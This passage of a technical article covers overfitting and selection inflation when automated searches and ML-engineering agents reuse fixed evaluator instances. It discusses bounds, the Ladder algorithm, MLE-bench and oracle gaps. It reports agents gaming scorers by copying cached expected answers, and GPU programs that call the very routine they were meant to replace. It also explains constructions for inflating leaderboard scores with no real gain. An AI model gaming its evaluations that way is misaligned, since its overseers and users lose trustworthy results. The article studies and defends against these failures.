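# Overfitting to evaluator instances in partially verifiable machine-learning research tasks

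## Exact scores that stand in for a goal

Overfitting means adjusting a model or program to accidental features of the examples at hand, so that it does well on those examples and worse on new ones. It usually happens in training, but it can also happen when a person or a machine tries many models and keeps whichever does best on the same set of examples. AI systems that do machine-learning research write a program, check its score, revise the program and try again, hundreds or thousands of times. The fixed examples that produce the score are the evaluator instances. They may be the labeled images of a validation set, five packing problems, or four input sizes on which a program for a graphics processor (GPU) has to run fast.

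A research task is partially verifiable when a program can compute its score exactly, without human judgment, but a high score does not guarantee that the solution meets the real goal. Many technical objectives have this form. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, mentions making GPU programs faster, making materials conduct better and reducing the error of numerical methods.

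### What a check can settle

Some exact checks fully verify a result. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, no three of which sum to zero in arithmetic modulo 3. Mathematicians want the largest cap set in each dimension, but know its exact size only up to dimension six. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Any two vectors determine the one vector that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can verify the cap set by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the set never contains that third vector. Only four of 140 runs found a cap set of this size, but the 136 failures don't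 weaken the result, because the check is exact. If the score had been noisy, the best of 140 runs would have owed part of its lead to luck.

Whether a check is enough also depends on the goal. For someone who wants a construction for every dimension, the sizes found in a few dimensions are only evidence. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes this distinction for AlphaEvolve, a successor of FunSearch. The system finds explicit constructions that a program can check, but mathematicians still have to prove the general statement and design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend.

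Other research tasks have no exact score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the output. Competent graders can disagree about such work, and rerunning the agent's code will not resolve the disagreement.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank these checks in *Autonomous Research Agents*. A proof checker ranks highest because its acceptance entails that the theorem is true, and a model's opinion of its own output ranks lowest. Executable tests come just below the proof checker. The survey's authors rate the signal from these tests as objective and hard to fake, although a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. That rating is fair, but a program can still legitimately score well on the instances used to test it and poorly on others.

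Terminology varies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses "semi-verifiable" for tasks that allow partial checking or that someone must reformulate before a program can check them. In a partially verifiable task, the check itself is complete, but the goal includes more than it measures.

### The search loop

Systems that search against an exact score share a common loop:

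1. A language model proposes a program, usually by altering earlier programs that did well.
2. The system runs the program on the evaluator instances.
3. A scorer turns the outputs into a single number, often an average over instances. Programs that crash or give invalid output drop out.
4. The system keeps the best programs and discards the rest.
5. The survivors go into the next prompt, sometimes with detailed feedback, and the loop starts again.

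Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, uses the barest version to speed up GPU programs. There is one current best program and one challenger per round. If $p_{k-1}$ is the current best, $c_k$ the challenger and $S$ the score, then

$$p_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } S(c_k) > S(p_{k-1}) \\ p_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

FunSearch keeps a large pool of programs. Each prompt contains two of the better ones, sorted by score, and the language model writes a third. The published results took on the order of a million samples. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer. For bin packing, its system holds 20 programs and requests 100 new ones in each of 20 generations, so it still scores about 2,000 candidates on the same five packing problems.

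The visible score is the number that a search uses to decide which candidates to keep. The term applies even when the language model has no access to the data behind the score. For example, a FunSearch prompt contains programs sorted by score, but none of the problems used to score them. Each decision to keep or drop a program still carries a little information about those problems into the next round. Adaptive reuse means scoring new candidates on the same instances after earlier scores have shaped those candidates.

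### Kaggle competitions and packing problems

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which entrants receive data, build a model that makes predictions, and compete on a metric that the organizers fix in advance. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turns 75 of these competitions into a test for AI agents. An agent gets the competition description and training data with answers, and has up to 24 hours to submit predictions for a test set whose answers it does not have. Kaggle often keeps its own test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets, in most cases by setting aside a tenth of the original training data.

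Grading code then computes the competition's metric and places the result on the leaderboard of human entrants. A bronze medal requires placing in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams took part, the top 100 if 250 to 999 did, and the top 10% if 1,000 or more did. Silver and gold have stricter cutoffs. The benchmark's headline figure is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

Kaggle often lets people submit up to five entries a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard uses other test data. Chan and colleagues found that entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, and took their medal cutoffs from the private one. They also withheld test scores from agents during a run, letting them ask a server only whether a file has a valid format. An agent that needs a score to guide its search must therefore compute one on part of its training data. This is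 its visible score, and the test score comes only after the search ends.

Online bin packing is a much smaller problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple rules are the usual baselines. First fit puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the fullest bin that can still hold it. Suppose two open bins have 45 and 70 units left and an item of size 40 arrives. Best fit chooses the bin with 45 and leaves a gap of 5, which is wasted unless an item of size 5 or less arrives later.

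Both rules in effect rank the bins, and the search evolves this ranking. Each candidate is a short function that takes the item's size and the space left in each bin and returns a number for every bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest number. The rest of the packing program stays fixed. Liu and colleagues score a candidate on five lists of 5,000 items each, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (here a roughly bell-shaped curve) and bins of capacity 100. For each list, they divide a lower bound on the number of bins needed by the number the candidate used, then average the five ratios. A score of 1 would be perfect. The score is exact for those five lists, but a packing rule is meant to do well on new ones.

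### Training, validation and test data

The standard defense against overfitting in machine learning is to split the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the usual three parts. Training data determine the model's parameters. Validation data guide choices such as the architecture, when to stop training, or the threshold for a positive answer. Researchers leave the test data unused until they have one finished procedure to assess. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that the test set will act as a fresh sample.

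Data should be classified by how they are used, whatever their label. A set of examples used to decide when to stop training is development data, even if its file name contains the word "test". The five packing lists are also validation data, because the search uses them to choose which function to keep, even though it fits no parameters to them in the ordinary sense.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the problem formally for research agents. Let $R(h)$ be the true risk of a model $h$, meaning its average loss over the whole distribution of data, and let $\hat{R}_{\text{val}}(h)$ be its average loss on the validation examples. The agent trains a model, asks for feedback from the validation set, decides what to try next, and after many rounds reports its best model $\hat{h}$. The quantity of interest is

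$$R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_{\text{val}}(\hat{h}),$$

which is positive when the model is worse than it looked. Nobody can observe $R$ directly. In practice researchers estimate it with a held-out evaluator, a scorer on instances that played no part in the search or in the choice of the final candidate. The difference between the score on the selection data and the score on the held-out data is the validation–test gap. To measure it, Bertran and colleagues gave each task three separate splits, let feedback to the agent come only from the validation split, and ran the held-out split after the fact.

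### From the visible score to the goal

A small gap on held-out data is good news about only part of the distance between a score and a goal. Write $V$ for a candidate's visible score, $P$ for the distribution that supplied the evaluator instances, and $Q$ for the distribution that matters in use. Let $E_P$ and $E_Q$ be the candidate's expected scores on fresh instances from each, and $G$ its actual value for the goal. Then

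$$V - G = (V - E_P) + (E_P - E_Q) + (E_Q - G).$$

The last bracket is a literal subtraction only if one can express the goal on the same scale as the score, which is often impossible. The formula still works as a way to distinguish what different tests measure.

The bracket $V - E_P$ compares the score on these particular instances with the expected score on fresh ones of the same kind. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 18 test cases, where one random split of the data yields 17 correct answers, or 94.4%, and another yields 14, or 77.8%. Larger test sets narrow the spread. For a model that is right on 80% of all cases, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 9.4 percentage points with 18 cases and 0.6 points with 5,000. For a model fixed in advance, the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A search that keeps the highest of many scores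 tends to keep the upward errors, and the resulting excess is called selection inflation.

The term $E_P - E_Q$ reflects a distribution shift, a change in the instances themselves, such as in their size or statistics. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined a packing rule that FunSearch had evolved on lists of 120 items. The rule beat the best-fit heuristic by 2.0% on average on lists of 500 items, but lost to it on lists of fewer than 90. Testing on another thousand lists of 120 items would not have exposed this weakness, because the rule's advantage at that length is real. A real gain on one distribution that shrinks or reverses on others is called specialization, and more validation data from the original distribution does not fix it.

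The remaining term, $E_Q - G$, is the difference between the metric and the goal. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% while increasing training time from one hour to ten. The change is often useless in practice, but a standard search would still select it. Held-out data cannot correct this choice if the held-out scorer also measures only accuracy.

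MLE-bench mainly concerns the first bracket. In their slides on the benchmark, Chan and colleagues include in their selection criteria that training and test data come from the same distribution, which largely excludes distribution shift. They also concede that Kaggle problems come with clean data and clear metrics, whereas real research includes finding the right metric.

Leakage can corrupt the measurement of all three brackets. It occurs when information about held-out data reaches the agent or its solution by a route the test's designers did not intend. An agent that has obtained the hidden answers is no longer tested on a fresh sample. If it knows which new sizes or parameters the test will use, it can prepare for exactly those, and if it knows the second measure reserved for checking the metric, it can optimize for that too. The measured difference is then too small, because leakage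 does not reduce the true difference.

### Overfitting and defeating the scorer

Overfitting can happen without intent and without a fault in the scorer. Gallego ran three frontier language models in the simple loop described above, without telling them to game the score. They repeatedly produced GPU programs that were fast on the measured configurations and slow or wrong on others. Selecting programs on the measured configurations was enough to cause this, even though the scorer correctly timed and checked every configuration it was given.

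Defeating the scorer is a different failure, in which a candidate gets the score without doing the task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents with access to the file system found cached results from earlier runs, copied the expected answers into their output and scored 47 out of 47. The same skill scored 68.1% in an emptied sandbox without tools. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports programs that called the existing routine they were supposed to replace, and others that wrapped its output in a custom program that only copied it.

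Rerunning a candidate on the same instances, with cached files removed and forbidden calls blocked, helps distinguish overfitting from defeating the scorer. If the score collapses, the candidate had defeated the scorer, and the scorer needs improving. An overfitted candidate keeps its score in this rerun and scores lower only on new instances. Reading an agent's account of its work is a poor substitute for either test. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists fitting to evaluator feedback and silent leakage between training and test data among the failures that often emerge only when someone recomputes a result from the agent's code.

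## How repeated selection inflates a score

Suppose a search compares 100 image classifiers on the same 5,000 validation images, and each classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 90%. Their measured accuracies still differ by chance, with a standard deviation (the standard error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{5000}} \approx 0.0042,$$

or 0.42 percentage points. Most of the classifiers score between 89.6% and 90.4%. But the search keeps only the highest of the 100 scores.

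### The luckiest of many equal candidates

If the classifiers make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy of 90%. The winner therefore scores about 91.1%, of which 1.1 points are selection inflation, and it would score about 90% on 5,000 new images. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.65 points with ten to 1.6 points with 10,000. The number of images matters more. With 500 images instead of 5,000, the best of 100 candidates scores on average 3.4 points too high.

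Real candidates are rarely independent. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard images. If the validation set happens to contain few of those images, all the scores rise together, and picking the highest adds little inflation. If the errors of every pair of classifiers have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy share a tenth of their errors if they are independent. If they share 77.5%, the correlation is 0.75 and the inflation falls by half, to about 0.5 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this extends the useful life of a test set both in theory and in experiments.

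Real differences in quality between candidates also reduce the inflation. Suppose the true accuracies have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of one point. The highest score among 100 candidates is then about 2.7 points above the average, of which 2.3 points are real and 0.4 are luck. Selection inflation is therefore worst when a search has run out of real improvements and keeps comparing candidates that are about equally good.

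### Candidates fixed in advance

These figures are averages, and an unlucky validation set can mislead more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee for $k$ classifiers that someone chose without looking at the validation data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples. The chance that at least one of $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large (the union bound). Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

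$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 candidates, 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound means that, with 95% probability, all 100 scores are within 2.9 points of the classifiers' true accuracies. The bound is larger than the average inflation of 1.1 points partly because it has to hold for classifiers of any accuracy, including those near 50%, whose scores are noisiest. It holds even if the classifiers' errors are not independent.

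Because $k$ appears inside a logarithm, even a million candidates raise the bound only to 4.2 points. This guarantee applies when someone lists the settings in advance, tries them all and keeps the best, but not when the choice of later candidates depends on earlier scores.

### Extracting the answers from the scores

A simple construction shows how much worse adaptive reuse can be. It appears in both Blum and Hardt's paper and *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Take a task with two labels that are equally common, and ignore the data entirely:

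1. Generate $k$ random label vectors, each with one coin flip per validation example, and submit them for scoring.
2. Whenever a vector scores below half, flip all its labels. An accuracy of 49.3% becomes 50.7%.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the $k$ vectors, and submit the result.

A random vector's accuracy typically differs from one half by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.56 points for 5,000 examples. After the flips, all of these deviations point in the right direction, so each vote is correct with a probability of about 50.56%. One such vote is almost worthless. Over many votes, however, the expected lead of the correct label grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. As long as $k$ is small compared with $n$, the visible accuracy of the majority vote is about

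$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 500 vectors, this comes to 60%. The accuracy on fresh data is still 50%, because the procedure has not learned how the labels relate to the images.

Blum and Hardt tested a version that discards the below-half vectors instead of flipping them. They used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the score on a simulated public leaderboard. The attack used no information about which 4,000 these were. The leaderboard score still improved steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near chance.

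The guarantee for fixed candidates still holds for the 500 random vectors, since they existed before anyone saw a score, but it fails for the majority vote. The vote could have been any of up to $2^{500}$ different vectors, depending on which random vectors scored below half, and the union bound has to cover them all. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the formula turns the logarithm into a term proportional to $k$, so the possible error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 queries on 5,000 examples, the possible error is 14 points, ignoring constant factors, and the random-label construction achieves 4.5 points.

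The next table compares the three calculations for 5,000 validation examples. All entries are in percentage points.

| Number of candidates | Average inflation, equal and independent candidates with 90% accuracy | Bound for candidates fixed in advance, 95% confidence | Inflation from random labels and a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 29 |

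Exact scores give an analyst more information than whether a vector is above or below half, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that they can't make the error much larger. A score on $n$ examples has only $n+1$ possible values, so $k$ scores can lead an analyst to at most $(n+1)^k$ different candidates. The largest error is then of order $\sqrt{k \ln(n+1)/n}$.

In the construction, only the final vote depends on any score. This fits an observation from earlier work, repeated in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya, 2019), that choosing each query in response to previous answers has a negligible effect on the worst case. The inflation comes from combining the answers at the end. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) analyzes how a larger number of classes limits the achievable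 inflation.

### The Ladder

The organizer of a competition can limit this damage by giving out less information. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. It works with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$ and start with a best loss of $R_0 = \infty$.
2. When submission $f_t$ arrives, compute its loss $R_S(f_t)$ on the hidden labels.
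3. If $R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta$, round the loss to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best, $R_t$. Otherwise keep $R_t = R_{t-1}$ and publish the old number again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best error rate so far is 10%. Submissions with error rates of 9.4% and 30% both get the answer "10%". This defeats the random-label attack, because almost no random vector beats the previous best by a full step, and the attacker cannot tell which of the rest to flip.

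The Ladder's guarantee concerns the leaderboard error, the largest difference at any point between the published number and the true loss of the best submission so far. With a suitable step size, this error is with high probability at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The proof again counts the candidates that the feedback could have led to. A loss that starts at 1 or less can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. A list of when those drops happened and what the new values were describes everything the participant has learned, and it takes far fewer bits than separate answers to thousands of submissions. A larger $\eta$ reveals less but makes the published number coarser, and balancing the two best gives the exponent of one third.

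The benefit appears only in long searches. With 5,000 examples and 100 submissions, the expression above and $\sqrt{k/n}$ are both about 14 points, ignoring constants. With 5,000 submissions, the expression above rises to only 15 points, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ rises to 100.

The Ladder does this by not giving accurate scores for most submissions. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen classifiers.

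Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version of the Ladder that needs no step size and instead requires the improvement to exceed $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' losses on individual examples. When they reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions under this rule, only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when scores are already reliable, but not that it would fix a leaderboard distorted by overfitting.

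Later work changed what the algorithm reveals. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents an attack that strongly biases the original Ladder. Adding random noise to the comparisons and published scores blocks the attack and improves the error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can beat $n^{-1/3}$ if its published scores stay close to the measured ones. Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents a version of the Ladder that returns a single bit per submission.

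### One bit per round

Gallego applies the same reasoning to search loops that evolve programs. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, the loop uses a pool of $N$ evaluator instances drawn at random, and the feedback over the whole search could carry at most $b$ bits. Then with probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's visible score exceeds its expected score on new instances by more than

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

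This bound holds for any method of proposing candidates, whether or not it is designed to exploit the score. With 5,000 instances, 100 rounds and $\beta = 0.05$, the bound is 8.5 points if the loop reports one bit per round. If it reports the exact accuracy each round, which takes about 12.3 bits, the bound rises to 29 points.

The bound is useless when there are only a handful of instances. Gallego calculates that for ten rounds on three configurations, the bound is 1.33 times the range of possible scores, even with only one bit of feedback per round. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the actual loop provided.

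An upper bound only limits inflation. To show that inflation this large can happen, Gallego needs an assumption called richness, which says that a program can detect what kind of instance it is running on and behave differently for each kind. Formally, there is a rule that sorts instances into $m$ equally likely groups. However these groups are divided into favored, neglected and neutral ones, some program scores $\mu_0 + \sigma$ on the favored groups, $\mu_0 - \sigma$ on the neglected ones and $\mu_0$ on the neutral ones. This is easy to satisfy for programs that can read their own input size or parameters, as the GPU programs in Gallego's experiments could.

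The attack pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that favors the first group and neglects the second, and checks only whether this program scores at least as well as a neutral one. The result shows which group has more instances in the pool. If a pool of 48 contains six instances of one group and two of the other, favoring the larger group raises the average by $4\sigma/48$. The final program favors the larger group in every pair.

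On new instances the groups are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the program's expected score is exactly $\mu_0$. Its visible score is higher by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

on average, provided that $m$ is at most $N/4$. The attack uses $m/2$ one-bit answers, so the inflation is of order $\sqrt{b/N}$, the same rate as the upper bound. With 48 instances, 12 groups and the largest possible $\sigma$, the formula guarantees about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation the inflation was 14 points, from just six bits.

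The theorem compares each program with a fixed neutral program, but a real search loop compares it with the current best, which changes. A loop that reported only whether each program beat the current best might therefore be harder to exploit. Most loops, however, return full scores, from which the proposer can work out all the comparisons the attack needs.

Gallego also proves a partial converse. Suppose a program can single out at most $L$ specific configurations, and no configuration has a probability above $\mu_{\max}$. The expected inflation is then at most $2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu_{\max}/N}$. A cryptographic program might face only a few standard moduli, so a few branches can cover them all. If the evaluator instead draws input sizes from about 100,000 possible values, singling out 128 of them inflates the expected score by at most $0.018\sigma$ with a pool of 2,048 instances.

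This protection disappears if the program can test for ranges, because it can then split the 100,000 sizes into a few equally likely intervals, recreating the groups that the attack needs.

### Why reused human benchmarks held up

If the worst case were typical, the best-known benchmarks in machine learning would have become useless years ago. Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small images) and ImageNet (a thousand classes) test images for almost a decade. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 test images, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. Their *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to more models and to ImageNet, and reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14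 points on ImageNet.

Severe overfitting to the old test images probably doesn't explain these drops. If it did, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10 the best model lost 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method lost 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet the best model lost 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

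Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to a distribution shift. The new images were slightly harder, despite the effort to match the old ones. When they chose only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original ImageNet levels. This makes it unlikely that overfitting explains most of the drop, but it doesn't rule out a point or so of selection inflation, which would be hard to detect within an 11-point drop.

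Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test, because their test examples are usually split at random between the public and private leaderboards. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the five competitions with larger differences, four had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth had a split that wasn't random.

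An average over all submissions could hide inflation among the top ones, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of this group were about one point too high. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, and its top submissions showed little sign of overfitting. If all those submissions had been a single adaptive search, $\sqrt{k/n}$ would have been 38 points, ignoring constant factors.

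A stricter statistical test found more large differences than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But the submissions were too similar for the test to be conclusive, and the differences themselves were small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Unlike the random-label attacker, these researchers submitted models that had learned from training data, and many of those models made the same mistakes. The researchers also tended to care only about beating the best previous result, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who uses the test set only to check for a clear improvement is in effect running the Ladder. The textbook does not consider model similarity and the leaderboard principle a complete explanation.

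An automated search with five evaluator instances can still overfit to them. The Kaggle results are reassuring mainly for large test sets, and the exceptions included the competitions with fewer than a few hundred examples in one part of the test set.

### When selection picks a worse candidate

An inflated score does no harm to the choice if the candidate with the best score is still the best one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often the search picks a candidate that isn't the best. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. An automated search tries many combinations and keeps the one with the lowest validation error.

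Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the best combination by validation error after $t$ trials. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best earlier winner:

$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

Suppose a search has three successive winners with validation errors of 10%, 9% and 8%, and true errors of 12%, 10% and 11%. The final validation–test gap is three percentage points, but the overtuning is one point, because the final winner's true error is one point higher than the second's. Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the search's largest true improvement, here two points, to get a relative overtuning of 0.5. A value above 1 means that the final winner is worse than the first.

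They calculated this for existing data from seven collections of tuning experiments, estimating the true error on separate test data. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a value below 0.1. In about 10%, the value was above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved the test result at any point, because the ratio is unstable there. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

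In 14,400 runs that each tried 500 random combinations, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by 47%. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut the odds by 38% compared with a single split. Overtuning increased with longer searches but eventually leveled off.

Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two forms of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and tries the settings that look most promising. Overall, the Bayesian methods did no worse than random search. Their odds of some overtuning were 9% and 21% higher, but when overtuning occurred, it was typically about a quarter smaller. One Bayesian method also ended with significantly better true performance relative to the best combination it had tried. The statistical model may smooth out some of the noise in individual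 scores, so a single lucky result has less influence on which settings are tried next.

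## Validation and test scores in machine-learning engineering agents

In the tuning experiments that Schneider and colleagues analyzed, the same code scored every combination of settings. An agent on MLE-bench usually has no fixed scorer and has to write its own scoring code.

### How an agent scores itself

AIDE, the strongest agent in the original MLE-bench tests, became the starting point for many later ones. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, rebuilt it to study its parts. Each candidate is a Python script, and the score comes about as follows:

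1. The script divides the labeled data into five parts, trains a model on four of them and computes the competition's metric on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has served once as validation data, then prints the average score (five-fold cross-validation).
2. The script also writes predictions for the test set to a file.
3. A second language model reads the printed output and extracts the score.
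4. The search uses the score to decide which scripts to revise.
5. When time runs out, the agent submits the predictions of the script with the best score.

Errors can enter at almost every step. The prompt instructs the language model to keep the evaluation consistent, but each script makes its own split, so a later script can use different folds or another random seed. A mediocre model can then score well because of a favorable split. The scoring code can contain a bug, and the second language model can misread the output. Even without these errors, using the same score to guide the search and pick the submission can cause selection inflation.

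*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an agent's script for a competition to predict whether a user preferred the first of two chatbot answers, the second or neither. The metric is log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and grows as the probability given to the true outcome shrinks. The script stored the true outcomes as text but specified the labels as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the scoring function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions. A search that selects models by this score would rate an unremarkable model as perfect, and no later candidate could replace it. Fresh validation data would not expose the mistake, because the faulty code would return 0.0 on that data too.

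### Search policies and operators

Toledo and colleagues split an agent into a search policy, which chooses the scripts to work on, and operators, which turn them into new scripts. AIDE's operators write a first draft, improve a working script, repair a broken one, and add a summary of earlier attempts to the prompt. The new set of operators, AIRA, limits that summary to the most relevant attempts, asks for more complex ideas once a script has several revisions, and encourages the model to reason for longer. Another operator merges two scripts.

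They combined these operators with three policies. The greedy policy always revises the script with the best validation score. The evolutionary policy keeps a population of fixed size, picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the worst scripts with the offspring. Monte Carlo tree search starts from the root of the tree of revisions and repeatedly moves to the child $v$ with the highest value of

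$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the average validation score on that branch, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to it, $u$ is the parent, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second term favors branches the search has rarely visited, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

Toledo and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, a mostly easier subset. The language model DeepSeek R1 made 20 attempts at each competition, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. With AIDE's operators, the choice of policy made hardly any difference. The greedy policy won medals in 39.8% of attempts with those operators and 45.5% with the new ones, and tree search with the new operators reached 47%. The software environment had an even larger effect. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview rose from the originally published 35.2% to 45.9% when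 it ran in the environment they had built.

They also compared each agent's actual medal rate with its perceived medal rate, the rate it would have had if its validation scores had been its test scores. Over 24 hours, AIDE's perceived rate kept climbing, while its actual rate leveled off and fell slightly. The agents with the new operators had a smaller gap, but it grew in runs of 90 hours. The actual medal rate of tree search began to fall after about 50 hours. That of the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined, although the agent's validation scores continued to improve.

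### What an oracle gap measures

To measure how much relying on validation scores lowered the agents' medal rates, Toledo and colleagues used test scores, which a real agent never sees. Using test scores only for the final choice raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. When test scores guided both the search and the final choice, the gains were 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary policy, 15 for the greedy policy with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE.

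A better final choice produced the whole gain for tree search and the evolutionary policy, but only part of it (more than 60%) for the two greedy agents, so misleading scores had also made the greedy agents' searches worse. This is plausible because a greedy agent keeps revising whichever script has the best score, even if that score is a fluke, whereas tree search averages the scores along a branch, which reduces the effect of a single lucky result.

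Toledo and colleagues describe the 9 to 13 points as systematic overfitting. The figure is an oracle gap, the difference in results between the real selection rule and choosing the candidate with the best test score. But a test set is also a finite sample, and the best score on it partly reflects luck, so some of the gap may not be overfitting.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and a medal requires a test score one standard error above their true performance. The candidate with the best validation score then wins a medal 16% of the time, like any other. If the candidates' errors on the test set are independent, at least one of the ten wins a medal 82% of the time. The oracle gap is 66 points, even though no selection rule could do better without using the test scores. The effect is smaller in a real search because candidates share many of their errors.

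*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) gives an example from another field. On a test of geometry problems, an oracle that chose among several models had an advantage of 0.079 in average accuracy, while chance alone would have produced an advantage of 0.078 on average.

An oracle gap is therefore an upper limit on what a better final choice could gain from the same candidates. It also differs from the validation–test gap, which does not harm the final choice as long as the best candidate still has the best validation score. The declining medal rates in the 90-hour runs are better evidence that the search was going wrong, because they were measured without an oracle.

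Toledo and colleagues also looked at the best test score among the $k$ candidates with the highest validation scores. Performance improved by about 10% when $k$ was three instead of one. Part of this gain is again luck, because three attempts at a noisy threshold succeed more often than one. However, the top candidates did better than the same number chosen at random, so the validation scores were informative, though unreliable for picking the single best candidate.

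### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

AIRA2, a later agent from much of the same team, takes the scoring away from the agent. Its protocol, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works like this:

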